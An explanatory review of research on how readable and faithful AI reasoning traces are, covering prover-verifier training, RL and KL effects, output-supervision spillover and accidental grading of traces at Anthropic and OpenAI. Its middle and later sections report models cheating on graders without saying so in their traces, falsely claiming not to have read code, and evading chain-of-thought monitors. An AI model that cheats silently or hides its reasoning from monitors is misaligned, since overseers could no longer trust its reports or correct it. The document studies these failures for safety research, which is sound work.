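Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to judge whether reasoning traces by 12 open models were correct. They scored the judges by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a judge flags most of the wrong traces and most of the traces it flags are wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models. On competition maths problems that most of the models failed, the judges scored 0.47 on its traces, compared with 0.63 for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1. Part of this gap may be due to the models making different kinds of mistakes.

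Across the 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to produce traces that were less useful to a weaker model trying to finish the problem. Among traces with correct answers, two reward models scored the more useful ones no higher than the rest. So training against an ordinary reward model is unlikely to make traces easier for a weaker model to check.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, let the verifier ask questions. In two stress tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions against the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers in the first test. In the second, the researchers told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 9.1%, though the difference could be due to chance. These low rates are encouraging,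 but the researchers didn't train either model further, and a prover trained against Haiku would very likely convince it more often.

The same pair did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. When Sonnet was not instructed to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong first answers without revision, but only 25% of its right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may lack the knowledge to test the difficult claims, and so challenges only the parts it partly understands. Clearer writing by the prover can't fully make up for a verifier's lack of knowledge.

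They also work out how many checks a fallible person needs. Suppose each check, when someone carries it out properly, misses a false claim with probability at most q. The person carries it out properly with probability at least c, and an honest model gives an adequate response with probability at least a. After n checks:

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

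With q = 0.2, c = 0.985 and a = 1, two checks let a false claim through at most 4.5% of the time and accept a true one at least 97% of the time. Ten checks almost rule out accepting a false claim, but the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims drops to 86%, because each check gives the person another chance to make a mistake.

The guarantee against false claims holds no matter how cleverly the model argues, but someone has to justify the value of q. For a conference schedule, a reviewer can check one of J requirements at random, which catches a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. With 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, a schedule must pass more than 300 checks before the risk of accepting a bad one falls to 5%. Few free-form arguments come with a list of requirements to check.

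### One model solves and another translates

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that some of the legibility tax arose because the model used the same trace both to work out the answer and to persuade the verifier. Kim and Lee built the alternative that Kirchner's team had suggested, in which one model solves the problem and another writes the justification.

They began by loosening the completeness condition, which in the 2024 version required the prover to be right on every problem. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the solutions that are right:

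if correct(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1

This seems a better definition. A model that sometimes fails can still be checkable, as long as the verifier rejects its failures.

Kim and Lee first train a solver to give correct answers, then keep it fixed. A translator takes the problem and the solver's working and writes a solution that the verifier can check. They call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, which is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness to the reasoning. A sneaky translator sees the same working, plus the true answer, and argues for a wrong one.

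The translator gets −2 if it changes the solver's answer or if its text scores no better than the average of its attempts. Otherwise, it gets its normalised verifier score when the solver was right and the negative of that score when the solver was wrong. This only mildly discourages the translator from making wrong answers persuasive. With four attempts per prompt, the normalised score can't reach 2, so a very persuasive translation of a wrong answer is still penalised less than an unpersuasive one.

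Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, with eight rounds of training. On 1,024 grade-school test problems, the accuracies were:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single-model game, rerun by Kim and Lee | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The prompt made this easier, because it states the solver's final answer and tells the translator to end with it. The gap to 22.3% probably also overstates the benefit of the split. The rerun used different models and a different training method from the 2024 study, and it stopped after four rounds. Kim and Lee add that its prover could not reason before writing the proof, which may have been another main cause of the low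 score.

It is much less clear whether the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier improved. The translations also became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

One of their samples gives some reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The trained solver calculates 126 for today, adds 42 and answers 168. The round 8 translation calculates 42 and 126, then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round calculates the same two numbers and answers 126. The right answer follows less obviously from its steps than the wrong one does. One sample can't show how common this is, but it can happen under this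 reward because the labels depend on the final number.

### What the translation leaves out

The translator's instructions are to use exactly the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. Suppose the solver in the triangle problem writes that it got 34, saw 30 on the sheet and went with 30. The translator can replace this with the Pythagoras derivation. The translation still earns full credit because the answer matches and every step is valid, even though it leaves out the sheet.

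A translation can't have helped cause the answer, because the solver chooses the answer before the translation is written. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) studies models that write a rationale and then a claim. It tests separately whether a program's verdict on the problem can be decoded from the rationale, whether the claim changes when the rationale does, and whether the rationale has a causal influence. A good translation could do well on the decoding test, but editing it would never change the solver's answer.

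The split may still help faithfulness indirectly. Kirchner and colleagues proposed it partly because they worried that training the trace to look good could teach a model to hide its intentions. With a separate translator, the verifier checks only the translation, not the solver's own trace. A developer could show the translation to users and keep the original for auditors. The original might be messy or unfaithful, but the solver would not have been trained to make it persuasive.

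For many purposes, users don't need to know how an answer was found. Programs that solve scheduling problems and logic puzzles search through too many possibilities for a user to follow. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) describes how such a program can record a proof that its answer is correct. The proof doesn't directly give users a step-by-step explanation, but it lets them trust the answer without retracing the search.

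*TRUE* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models, on the grounds that their traces are often written after the fact. It counts an explanation as trustworthy if a separate system that never sees the problem can follow the steps and recover the right answer, a test the Pythagoras derivation would pass.

Checkability is enough when the reader wants to know whether the answer is right, any error would appear in the text, and the reader can find it. Humanity's Last Exam is an example of the last condition failing. The proof must also address what the reader wanted to know. Zhang and colleagues note that checking a formal version of a claim doesn't show that the formal version matches the original.

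A valid justification can seriously mislead someone who wants to know why a model acted as it did. Suppose a model that screens job applications rejects someone because of their postcode, and a translator explains that the applicant lacks a certificate the job requires. The employer can confirm both facts. But the model may accept people from other postcodes who also lack the certificate, and the employer can't tell this from the explanation. To find out what the model was responding to, the employer would have to change the postcode and run the model again.

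In formal domains, a system can sometimes tie the readable proof to what the model did. In *SCOPE* (2026), a theorem prover, the model chooses a short series of operations, about six per problem, instead of writing prose. The system logs each operation with its inputs, a compiler turns the operations into a proof, and another program checks it. An auditor can see exactly which operations the model chose, but not why. Kim and Lee's translator can write any steps that lead to the same answer, so those steps may not match what the model did.

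## Keeping reasoning readable during reinforcement learning

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't train a model to write a trace that people can follow. The model that Kirchner and colleagues trained this way ended up writing largely unintelligible solutions, and other developers have seen milder versions of the problem. Developers can reward readable text directly, start by training on tidied-up examples, or penalise drift from an earlier model. However, penalising drift can cause a model that cheats to stop mentioning it in its trace.

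### What happens when only the answer counts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the company DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning, without worked examples. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning traces grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. But the traces were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the switching to the starting model, which had learned from text in several languages, mainly Chinese and English.

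Jose (2025) looked for a more severe failure. According to Roytburg and colleagues, Jose had an AI judge search traces for meaningless text. Such a judge should catch repetitive nonsense but would probably not flag a sensible trace that mixes two languages. Estimates of how common unreadable traces are therefore depend on which fault the researcher looks for.

### Whether correctness rewards lower faithfulness

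An unreadable trace can still be faithful, but *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) claims that reinforcement learning with checkable answers also lowers faithfulness, by 10 to 14 points, while preserving accuracy. It takes this figure from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which reports a narrower result.

Han and colleagues ask a model a question and record its reasoning and answer. Then they ask again, but start the trace with a flawed argument for a different answer and let the model continue. The model counts as faithful on that question if it meets two conditions:

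- **Consistency.** In both runs, the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion, or the text explains why the conclusion changed.
- **Influence.** The planted argument changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning, or its answer.

They tested 12 models on 7,186 questions and found about half of the outputs unfaithful. To isolate the effect of training, they also compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models:

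| Training after pretraining | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

The drops of 10 and 14 points are between the second row and the last. When MiMo went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its score stayed within a point of where it started. So the reward for correct answers cannot be the whole explanation, and it may do harm only after certain kinds of fine-tuning. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the test uses only questions where the planted argument opposes the model's own answer. Those made up 54% of questions for the MiMo model without fine-tuning and 72% for the one with both stages.

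The difference between those two MiMo models also varied a lot by subject. On maths, the model with both stages scored 7% and the other scored 34%. On legal questions, the model with both stages did better, scoring 86% to the other's 78%.

The influence condition has the same weakness as Lanham and colleagues' test with inserted mistakes. Under the formal definition, a model fails if it explicitly identifies the planted error and returns to its original answer, so training that made a model better at catching mistakes would lower its score. This probably doesn't account for most failures, though. In the main study, the most common fault was inconsistency after the planted argument, such as dropping the argument's conclusion without explanation.

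Han and colleagues also tested a reward from an open reproduction of DeepSeek's training code, which favours reasoning set out in steps. Inconsistent traces scored 0.67 on average and consistent ones 0.63, so adding this reward to make traces tidier would not have favoured the consistent ones.

Basu and Chakraborty's experiments suggest the opposite of the figure they cite. They had models write out their reasoning, removed one sentence at a time, and asked for the answer again. When the task was to classify a review as positive or negative, removing a sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88% of the time, but GPT-5.4's only 0.1% of the time. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes a model's answers depend on its written steps.

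The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Basu and Chakraborty count the two DeepSeek-R1 models as products of reinforcement learning, but both are distilled versions, smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the larger model's output. The o4-mini figures are also hard to believe. When they gave that model the full review and one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between two options would match the original answer about half the time, so the marking program probably couldn't read an answer in many of the replies.

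Han and colleagues' result is the better evidence, but it covers only two small model families. OpenAI found no material decline in monitorability during two much larger runs. Correctness rewards can apparently lower faithfulness in some training sequences, but it would be wrong to treat a drop of 10 to 14 points as typical.

### Rewarding a single language

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

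language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

This number, between 0 and 1, is simply added to the rest of the reward. Its effect depends on how DeepSeek's method compares attempts. The model answers each question 16 times, and training favours each attempt according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are right, and half are entirely in English while half are 98% English. Leaving out the reward for format, the total rewards are 2 and 1.98, and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as when half of the attempts are right, half are wrong and the language is identical. So on questions the model has mastered, a slight difference in language can affect training as much as correctness does on other questions. When the model gets a question right only some of the time, correctness has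 much more effect than language.

DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model rather than on R1 itself. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more in its reasoning as training went on. With the reward, its language stayed consistent, while its accuracy was about the same on maths and slightly lower on coding. DeepSeek accepted the lower accuracy because people prefer the more readable output.

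This seems an easy fix for a narrow problem. The reward only counts words, so an English trace earns the full reward even if it just calls the triangle's perimeter "a standard result". DeepSeek did not test whether the reward changed faithfulness. The reward could lower faithfulness if mixed-language text helped the model reason, and the model then had to do that reasoning without writing it down. The small loss on coding is consistent with this.

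### Fine-tuning on cleaned-up traces

DeepSeek also gave R1 a more readable starting point. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on several thousand traces, prepared roughly as follows:

1. Have R1-Zero answer a varied set of questions several times each.
2. Keep the attempts with a correct answer and a readable format.
3. Have people rewrite some traces in a natural, conversational style.
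4. Use these as examples for another model, which rewrites the rest and translates each trace into the language of its question.
5. Have people check the results.

Later, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 more reasoning examples from the partly trained model. It kept only those with correct answers and discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

A rewritten trace is no longer the text that led to R1-Zero's answer. This doesn't necessarily make the new model unfaithful, since it writes its own traces, but nothing in the procedure selects for faithful examples. The people in step 5 could check a rewrite against the original trace, but they couldn't check whether the original trace reflected how R1-Zero had actually reached its answer.

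DeepSeek's R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", because users find that style more intuitive and engaging. DeepSeek acknowledges that this may elicit "unwarranted trust", and says that the vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering choices. A sentence such as "let me check that" makes a trace more plausible even if no check follows.

Cleaning up a trace might also remove something the model needs. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, looked at whether the traces people find easiest to interpret are also the best training examples. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. The training examples all had correct answers but used different kinds of trace:

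- R1's original traces
- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini, in under 100 words
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the trace and the answer
- short traces that a program built from the relevant facts, which were correct by construction

R1's original traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, and the program's traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. Readers had the opposite preference. Bhambri and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each kind of trace on a five-point scale for qualities such as how easy it was to follow. R1's traces scored about 3.4, the explanations about 4.3, the summaries about 4.5 and the program's traces about 4.8. People also found R1's traces much more mentally demanding.

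One of the rated qualities was "faithfulness", but the rating measured whether the trace had gaps and agreed with the passage, not what caused the answer.

The study shows that the best trace for a reader need not be the best one for training, but it is weaker evidence that readability itself reduces accuracy. A summary of under 100 words leaves out most of a long trace, so the missing steps may have lowered accuracy, rather than the more readable style. DeepSeek had also already used clean-up and a language reward to make R1's traces more readable. A fairer test would keep every step and change only the wording, as DeepSeek tried to do. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning on one set of questions, so it is little evidence of what reinforcement learning would do with the same traces.

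Roytburg and colleagues' comparison of 12 models shows a similar pattern. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces, at 686 tokens on average, and backtracked least, but ranked only seventh for how much its traces helped a weaker model reach the answer. OpenReasoning-32B wrote more than eight times as much and ranked second. Concise text is easier to read, but it may leave out steps that a weaker reader needs.

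### A KL penalty can hide cheating

The KL penalty keeps text readable less directly, and only if the reference model already writes normally. DeepSeek used a light penalty (β = 0.001) when training R1-Zero, and every 400 steps it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. The penalty therefore slowed drift but didn't hold the model near its original style over the full 10,400 steps.

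In *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute report an unexpected side effect of KL penalties. They trained open-weight models on coding problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The grading software had flaws that let a model pass without solving the problem. The researchers described these flaws in the prompt and asked the models not to use them, but the models learned to cheat anyway because they were rewarded for passing the tests.

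The runs differed in whether the model mentioned cheating in its reasoning. Golechha and colleagues had a language model compare each trace with the code that followed, and counted a trace as unfaithful if the two didn't match, as when the model never discusses cheating and then cheats. For each of three random seeds, Olmo-3-32B produced less faithful traces when trained with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty was small, with β set to 0.02 and the KL term making up about 2–3% of the total loss.

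The result for Qwen-2.5-32B was less clear-cut because the model often cheated without saying so even when there was no penalty. Adding a penalty brought the rate of unfaithful traces close to 100%. Golechha and colleagues suspect that earlier fine-tuning on correct solutions to similar problems had already taught the model to write innocent-looking traces. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models learned to write two traces in a row and describe the cheating in only one, so a monitor would need to read both.

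### Why the penalty has this effect

The developer in this experiment never rewarded the content of the trace, but the KL penalty covers every token the model writes. For a trace t and answer y to prompt x, the cost divides into two parts:

β × log(π(t | x) / π_ref(t | x)) + β × log(π(y | x, t) / π_ref(y | x, t))

The first part of the penalty depends on how unusual the trace is for the reference model, and the second on how unusual the answer is given the trace. A reference model that has been asked not to cheat will rarely write out a plan to do so, so a trace containing such a plan incurs a high penalty. If the model being trained can cheat without writing a plan, it can earn the same reward with an ordinary-looking trace and a lower penalty. Golechha and colleagues found that traces drifted much less from the reference model in a run where they were unfaithful than in one where they were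 faithful.

The reweighting formula from the invented solution-sheet example shows when this matters. Open and silent cheating earn the same reward, so training multiplies their starting probabilities by the same factor and preserves the ratio between them. Take an invented model that starts with an ordinary trace 99% of the time and a plan to cheat 1% of the time:

| | Can cheat without a plan | Needs a plan to cheat |
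|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace, then cheating | 99% × 2% = 1.98% | 99% × 0.01% ≈ 0.01% |
| Plan to cheat, then cheating | 1% × 50% = 0.5% | 1% × 50% = 0.5% |
| Share of cheating that is silent | 80% | 2% |

In the first column, nearly all of the model's cheating after training would still split 80 to 20 between silent and open. In the second, the penalty still discourages a written plan, but the model cannot get the reward without one, so it writes the plan and the trace shows the cheating. Golechha and colleagues expect the same contrast. They think a trace becomes unfaithful when there is a flaw to exploit, the model can exploit it without written reasoning, and something pulls the trace back towards its usual style. Without that pull, they expect the trace to describe the cheating by default, though it may drift.

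### Two ways to reduce the effect

One remedy is to apply the KL penalty to the answer and leave the trace free. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful traces.

A penalty on the answer alone should favour open cheating, because cheating code is less unusual after a trace that plans it. It is therefore a little surprising that the penalty didn't have a larger effect. Something else must also be keeping the cheating out of the trace, as Qwen's behaviour without any penalty suggests.

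The researchers also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the judge found the trace unfaithful, compared with the 4 points a model received for cheating successfully. The traces became faithful, but the model kept cheating. The same judge determined the penalty and measured the final result, so some of the improvement could come from traces that satisfy this judge in particular. Golechha and colleagues worry that optimising a trace for faithfulness might also make it less useful for monitoring.

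A judge that reads only the text can work here because the cheating is visible in the code, unlike the copying in the triangle problem.

The faithful models did significantly worse than the models that cheated silently on separate tests of misaligned behaviour. This was true both of models trained without a KL penalty and of models trained with both the KL and faithfulness penalties, so the missing KL penalty can't be the only reason. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that spells out its plans to cheat may learn the bad behaviour more deeply and carry it over to other situations.

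If that is right, developers face a trade-off, but only once a model is already learning to cheat. If the reasoning trace shows the cheating, they have a chance to notice it and fix the flawed environment, which would remove the source of both problems. A model that cheats without mentioning it in the trace may look better on other tests, but developers would not get that warning.

### Whether this happens in commercial training

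Golechha and colleagues say the likelihood is hard to estimate. The flaws in their experiment had appeared in environments that Anthropic used to train its models. Current models also seem able to find such flaws without writing out their reasoning. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini environments with known weaknesses and no room to reason, the models almost always identified the weaknesses.

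It is less clear how much pressure developers put on the trace. DeepSeek and Kimi, another Chinese developer, use a KL penalty or something very similar, but some newer training methods drop it. The leading American companies don't publish these details. The flaws in the experiment were also easy to exploit, and the same exploits worked on every problem. Commercial models may be more faithful to begin with, and their developers may filter out environments with obvious weaknesses.

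The finding makes one common assurance less informative, because a developer can truthfully say that no reward model scored its model's traces even if a KL penalty shaped them throughout training. Golechha and colleagues argue that companies that claim not to optimise the trace should also report such indirect pressures. Length penalties are another example, and rewards for how an answer looks can also affect the trace.

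### The disputed case of o3

Safety training may also affect how traces read. DeepSeek based R1's safety reward on the whole response, including the trace, but based its helpfulness reward only on the final summary to avoid interfering with the reasoning. OpenAI trained o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025, partly with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Some of o3's traces repeat words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" so often that the text makes little sense, and people disagree about whether safety training caused this.

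The main evidence that safety training caused o3's extreme repetition is an informal comparison with versions from before that stage, which did not appear to have such extreme repetition. But the traces from those versions were already strange. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) quotes phrases such as "Myself want to pass" and "They can inspect vantage of conversation" from late in o3's training for general capability, before any safety training.

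Some words had also changed their meaning. During the same stage, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be grading or monitoring it. The researchers noticed this only after extensive reading by hand. Shifted meanings are harder to detect than nonsense because a reader can follow the sentence and still misunderstand it. DeepSeek's language reward would give such text the maximum score, since every word is English.

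So capability training very probably made o3's wording odd, and a later stage may have made the repetition worse. Safety training wasn't necessarily responsible, since a bug or the amount of reinforcement learning could have had the same effect. Settling the question would require continuing training from the same saved version of the model with and without the safety stage, then comparing the traces.

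OpenAI's study also measured how often o3 wrote about how a task might be graded or monitored. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the share of traces mentioning this fell from 54.9% before safety training to 2.7% in the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the share of such traces rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the fall in the first test means that the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

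## Rewards on the answer that change the reasoning

Some developers keep graders from reading reasoning traces for safety reasons, whereas DeepSeek did so with R1's helpfulness reward for other reasons. In 2025, OpenAI found that penalising a model for bad content in its traces can teach it to keep misbehaving in ways that a monitor reading the traces can't detect. Showing the grader only the answer is meant to avoid this, but a reward on the answer can still change the trace, an effect known as spillover.

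### How the reward reaches the trace

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) identifies two ways that rewards on the answer can change the reasoning. The first is generalisation: the same model writes the trace and the answer, so a habit it learns for one can carry over to the other. If training teaches a model never to mention the solution sheet in its answers, the model may also stop mentioning the sheet in its traces.

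The second route would exist even if the model kept its habits for the two texts completely separate. A model writes its answer after its trace and tends to continue in the same vein. A trace that mentions the sheet is therefore more likely to lead to an answer that mentions it, which the grader then penalises. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the model's parameters in proportion to:

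R(y) × [∇ log π(t | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, t)]

Here R(y) is the reward for the answer y. The first term in the brackets is the direction of change that makes the trace t more probable, and the second is the same for the answer. The reward depends only on the answer, but it multiplies both terms, so training also reinforces whatever trace came before a high-scoring answer.

Take an invented model that mentions the sheet in half of its traces:

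| Trace | Share of responses | Chance that the answer also mentions the sheet | Responses with an acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the sheet | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Doesn't mention it | 50% | 10% | 45% |

Suppose that training eliminates every answer that mentions the sheet and leaves the other responses in their original proportions, as the reweighting formula from the earlier solution-sheet example predicts when the penalty is much larger than β. Out of every 100 original responses, 55 remain, and 10 of those have a trace that mentions the sheet. The share of such traces therefore falls from 50% to about 18%, although nobody graded the traces. If the trace had no influence on whether the answer mentioned the sheet, the share would stay at 50%.

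### Experiments on a small model

In early experiments on spillover, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on puzzles. One puzzle described objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and stated which of them set off a detector. The model had to work out whether a new object would set it off, then reply with an answer and a brief explanation. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the reply, and in some runs the word also disappeared from the reasoning trace, even though the puzzle was about a detector.

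This is a clear case of spillover, but the model wasn't necessarily hiding anything. It could have reasoned just as openly in other words.

In a second task, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit the number to a checking program. The researchers had changed the program's target so that the correct size always failed. The model could pass only by cheating, either by reading the target in the program's code or by editing the program to accept anything.

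The researchers first penalised the model for using the phrase "ground truth", the name of the variable that held the target, in its explanations. The phrase almost vanished from the traces too, but the model kept reading the variable and passed as often as before.

They then replaced the banned phrase with a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which penalised any mention of reading the program's code. The judge was given the model's explanation but not its trace or its commands. Over training, the model mentioned reading the code less in both the explanation and the trace. It passed 82.6% of the time on average, 11 points less than without the penalty, though a single run with four times as many attempts reached 87%. In most attempts, the model claimed it couldn't read the code in the same turn that it read it.

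The result with the judge is more worrying than the results with banned words, because the model couldn't satisfy the judge just by finding a synonym. The researchers also found the effect without much searching. The banned words were the first they tried, although they did have to adjust the judge's instructions somewhat.

Still, the tasks were artificial, and the penalty targeted the fact a monitor would want to know. Anyone who looked at the model's commands could also see it open the file. Spillover would do much more harm where the trace is the only evidence, for example when a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

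### Closing the two routes

One remedy is to have one model write the trace and another write the answer, so that habits the second model learns can't spread to the first. The researchers tried a simple version of this on the detector puzzle. It sometimes kept the word "detector" in the trace, but the results varied a lot between runs. Even with two models, the reward on the answer can still change the trace if the first model is trained on the total reward, because that model can learn to write traces that lead the second to acceptable answers.

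The second route can be closed by splitting the reward. Write R for the reward for completing the task and P for the penalty on the answer's wording. Ordinary training multiplies both terms by R − P. The alternative is:

R × [∇ log π(t | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, t)] − P × ∇ log π(y | x, t)

Training still adjusts the trace based on whether the model completed the task, which is necessary for the trace to become useful. The penalty changes only how the model writes its answer after the trace. In the invented example, half of the traces could still mention the sheet while the answers that follow them no longer do.

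*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* introduces a mitigation for each route. The two mitigations achieve a Pareto improvement over regular training, meaning that they improve monitorability, task performance or both without making either worse. So developers don't always have to accept a less capable model to get more informative traces.

Neither remedy makes the answer more honest. If the grader penalises any mention of the sheet, the model still learns to leave it out of the answer, and only someone who can read the trace will find out.

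### One text for monitors and another for users

OpenAI's policy is not to grade the traces of its reasoning models. Anthropic also aims not to supervise traces during training, and it shows users automatic summaries of them. Under this arrangement, a model's reasoning and conclusions reach people through the trace, the summary and the final answer, which each have a different target.

The trace is for monitoring, so it should be faithful at least about what a monitor looks for. Hiding the trace from graders removes one reason for the model to write a misleading one, but doesn't reward a faithful one. Less direct pressures remain, such as the KL penalty that Golechha and colleagues studied. The answer is for the user, and developers train it to be correct and to win approval, so plausibility is one of its targets. The summary should be readable and match the trace.

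A summary can match the trace and still mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. If the model copied 30 cm from the sheet and wrote the Pythagoras derivation to fit, an accurate summary of that derivation also leaves out the copying. Someone who reads only the summary can therefore rely on it only if the trace reflects what produced the answer and the summary reflects the trace.

A researcher could measure the second by taking traces that mention a hint and counting how many of their summaries also mention it. Suppose 80% of the traces behind hinted answers mention the hint, and summaries keep 60% of those mentions. A user who sees only the summary would learn about the hint 48% of the time, compared with 80% for a monitor with the full trace. A faithfulness score for the trace alone would therefore overstate how often the user learns about the hint.

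The summariser's training also matters. If developers trained it on users' approval, it would have the same incentive as any model whose explanations a reward model scores, and could learn to leave out awkward parts of the trace. Developers could instead train it on whether readers of the summary can answer questions about the trace.

### Anthropic's exposed traces

Even developers who try to keep traces from graders can expose them by accident. In a 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases the code included preference models, which could have favoured traces that looked good. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.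 It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without being caught. Among attempts with long traces, the rate of undetected success rose from roughly zero in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. The error probably doesn't fully explain this rise, since Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error.

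Anthropic also describes ways in which its training could shape traces without any error:

- Mythos Preview first learned to reason from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.
- Some of these transcripts had passed through filters that could see the traces.
- The model sometimes writes text that resembles its private reasoning in its replies to users. Training that makes the replies more user-friendly may therefore do the same to the traces, and make the model less likely to disclose secrets there.

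The last of these is spillover by generalisation. It needs no faulty code, so fixing the bug would leave it in place.

Some evidence is more reassuring. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well. This suggests that the model doesn't hide useful information in its wording, at least in maths. But the test can't detect unfaithful reasoning that leaves out a motive, because the paraphrase would leave it out too.

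This was not the first such mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) lists two others. A separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples in Opus 4.6's training, mostly near the end. Claude Opus 4's reasoning traces were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid exposing them.

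Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, thinks that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the 8% error. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one contains an exposed trace is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%. For the error below 0.01%, that chance is at most 1%.

A better way to find rare errors is to change only the trace and see whether the reward changes. This applies the logic of a counterfactual faithfulness test to the grader instead of the model. Computers can run the check on a very large number of samples. Redwood Research guesses that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

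Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks Claude's traces reveal much less of its reasoning than those of OpenAI's models. He attributes this largely to training that in effect optimises the traces, though not mainly to the accidental exposures. He thinks Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its private reasoning and its output, so rewards for the output affect both. This is informed speculation, but it fits the mechanism Anthropic describes.

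### OpenAI's accidental grading

Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently preventing this kind of mistake. OpenAI then scanned its past training runs with a new automated system and found that some graders had seen traces. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Instant through GPT-5.4 Instant, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against grading traces.

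OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* in response. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its author says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing these models.

OpenAI had three main pieces of evidence. First, graders that could see the trace gave much the same rewards as graders that couldn't. Second, the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Third, in experiments with various amounts of pressure on traces, the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the trace sounded, did not change. All but one of these experiments had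 more affected samples than any of the released models.

This makes a large effect unlikely. If the graders had given much higher scores when the traces looked innocent, their scores should have differed from those of graders without access to the traces, and the monitorability scores should have fallen.

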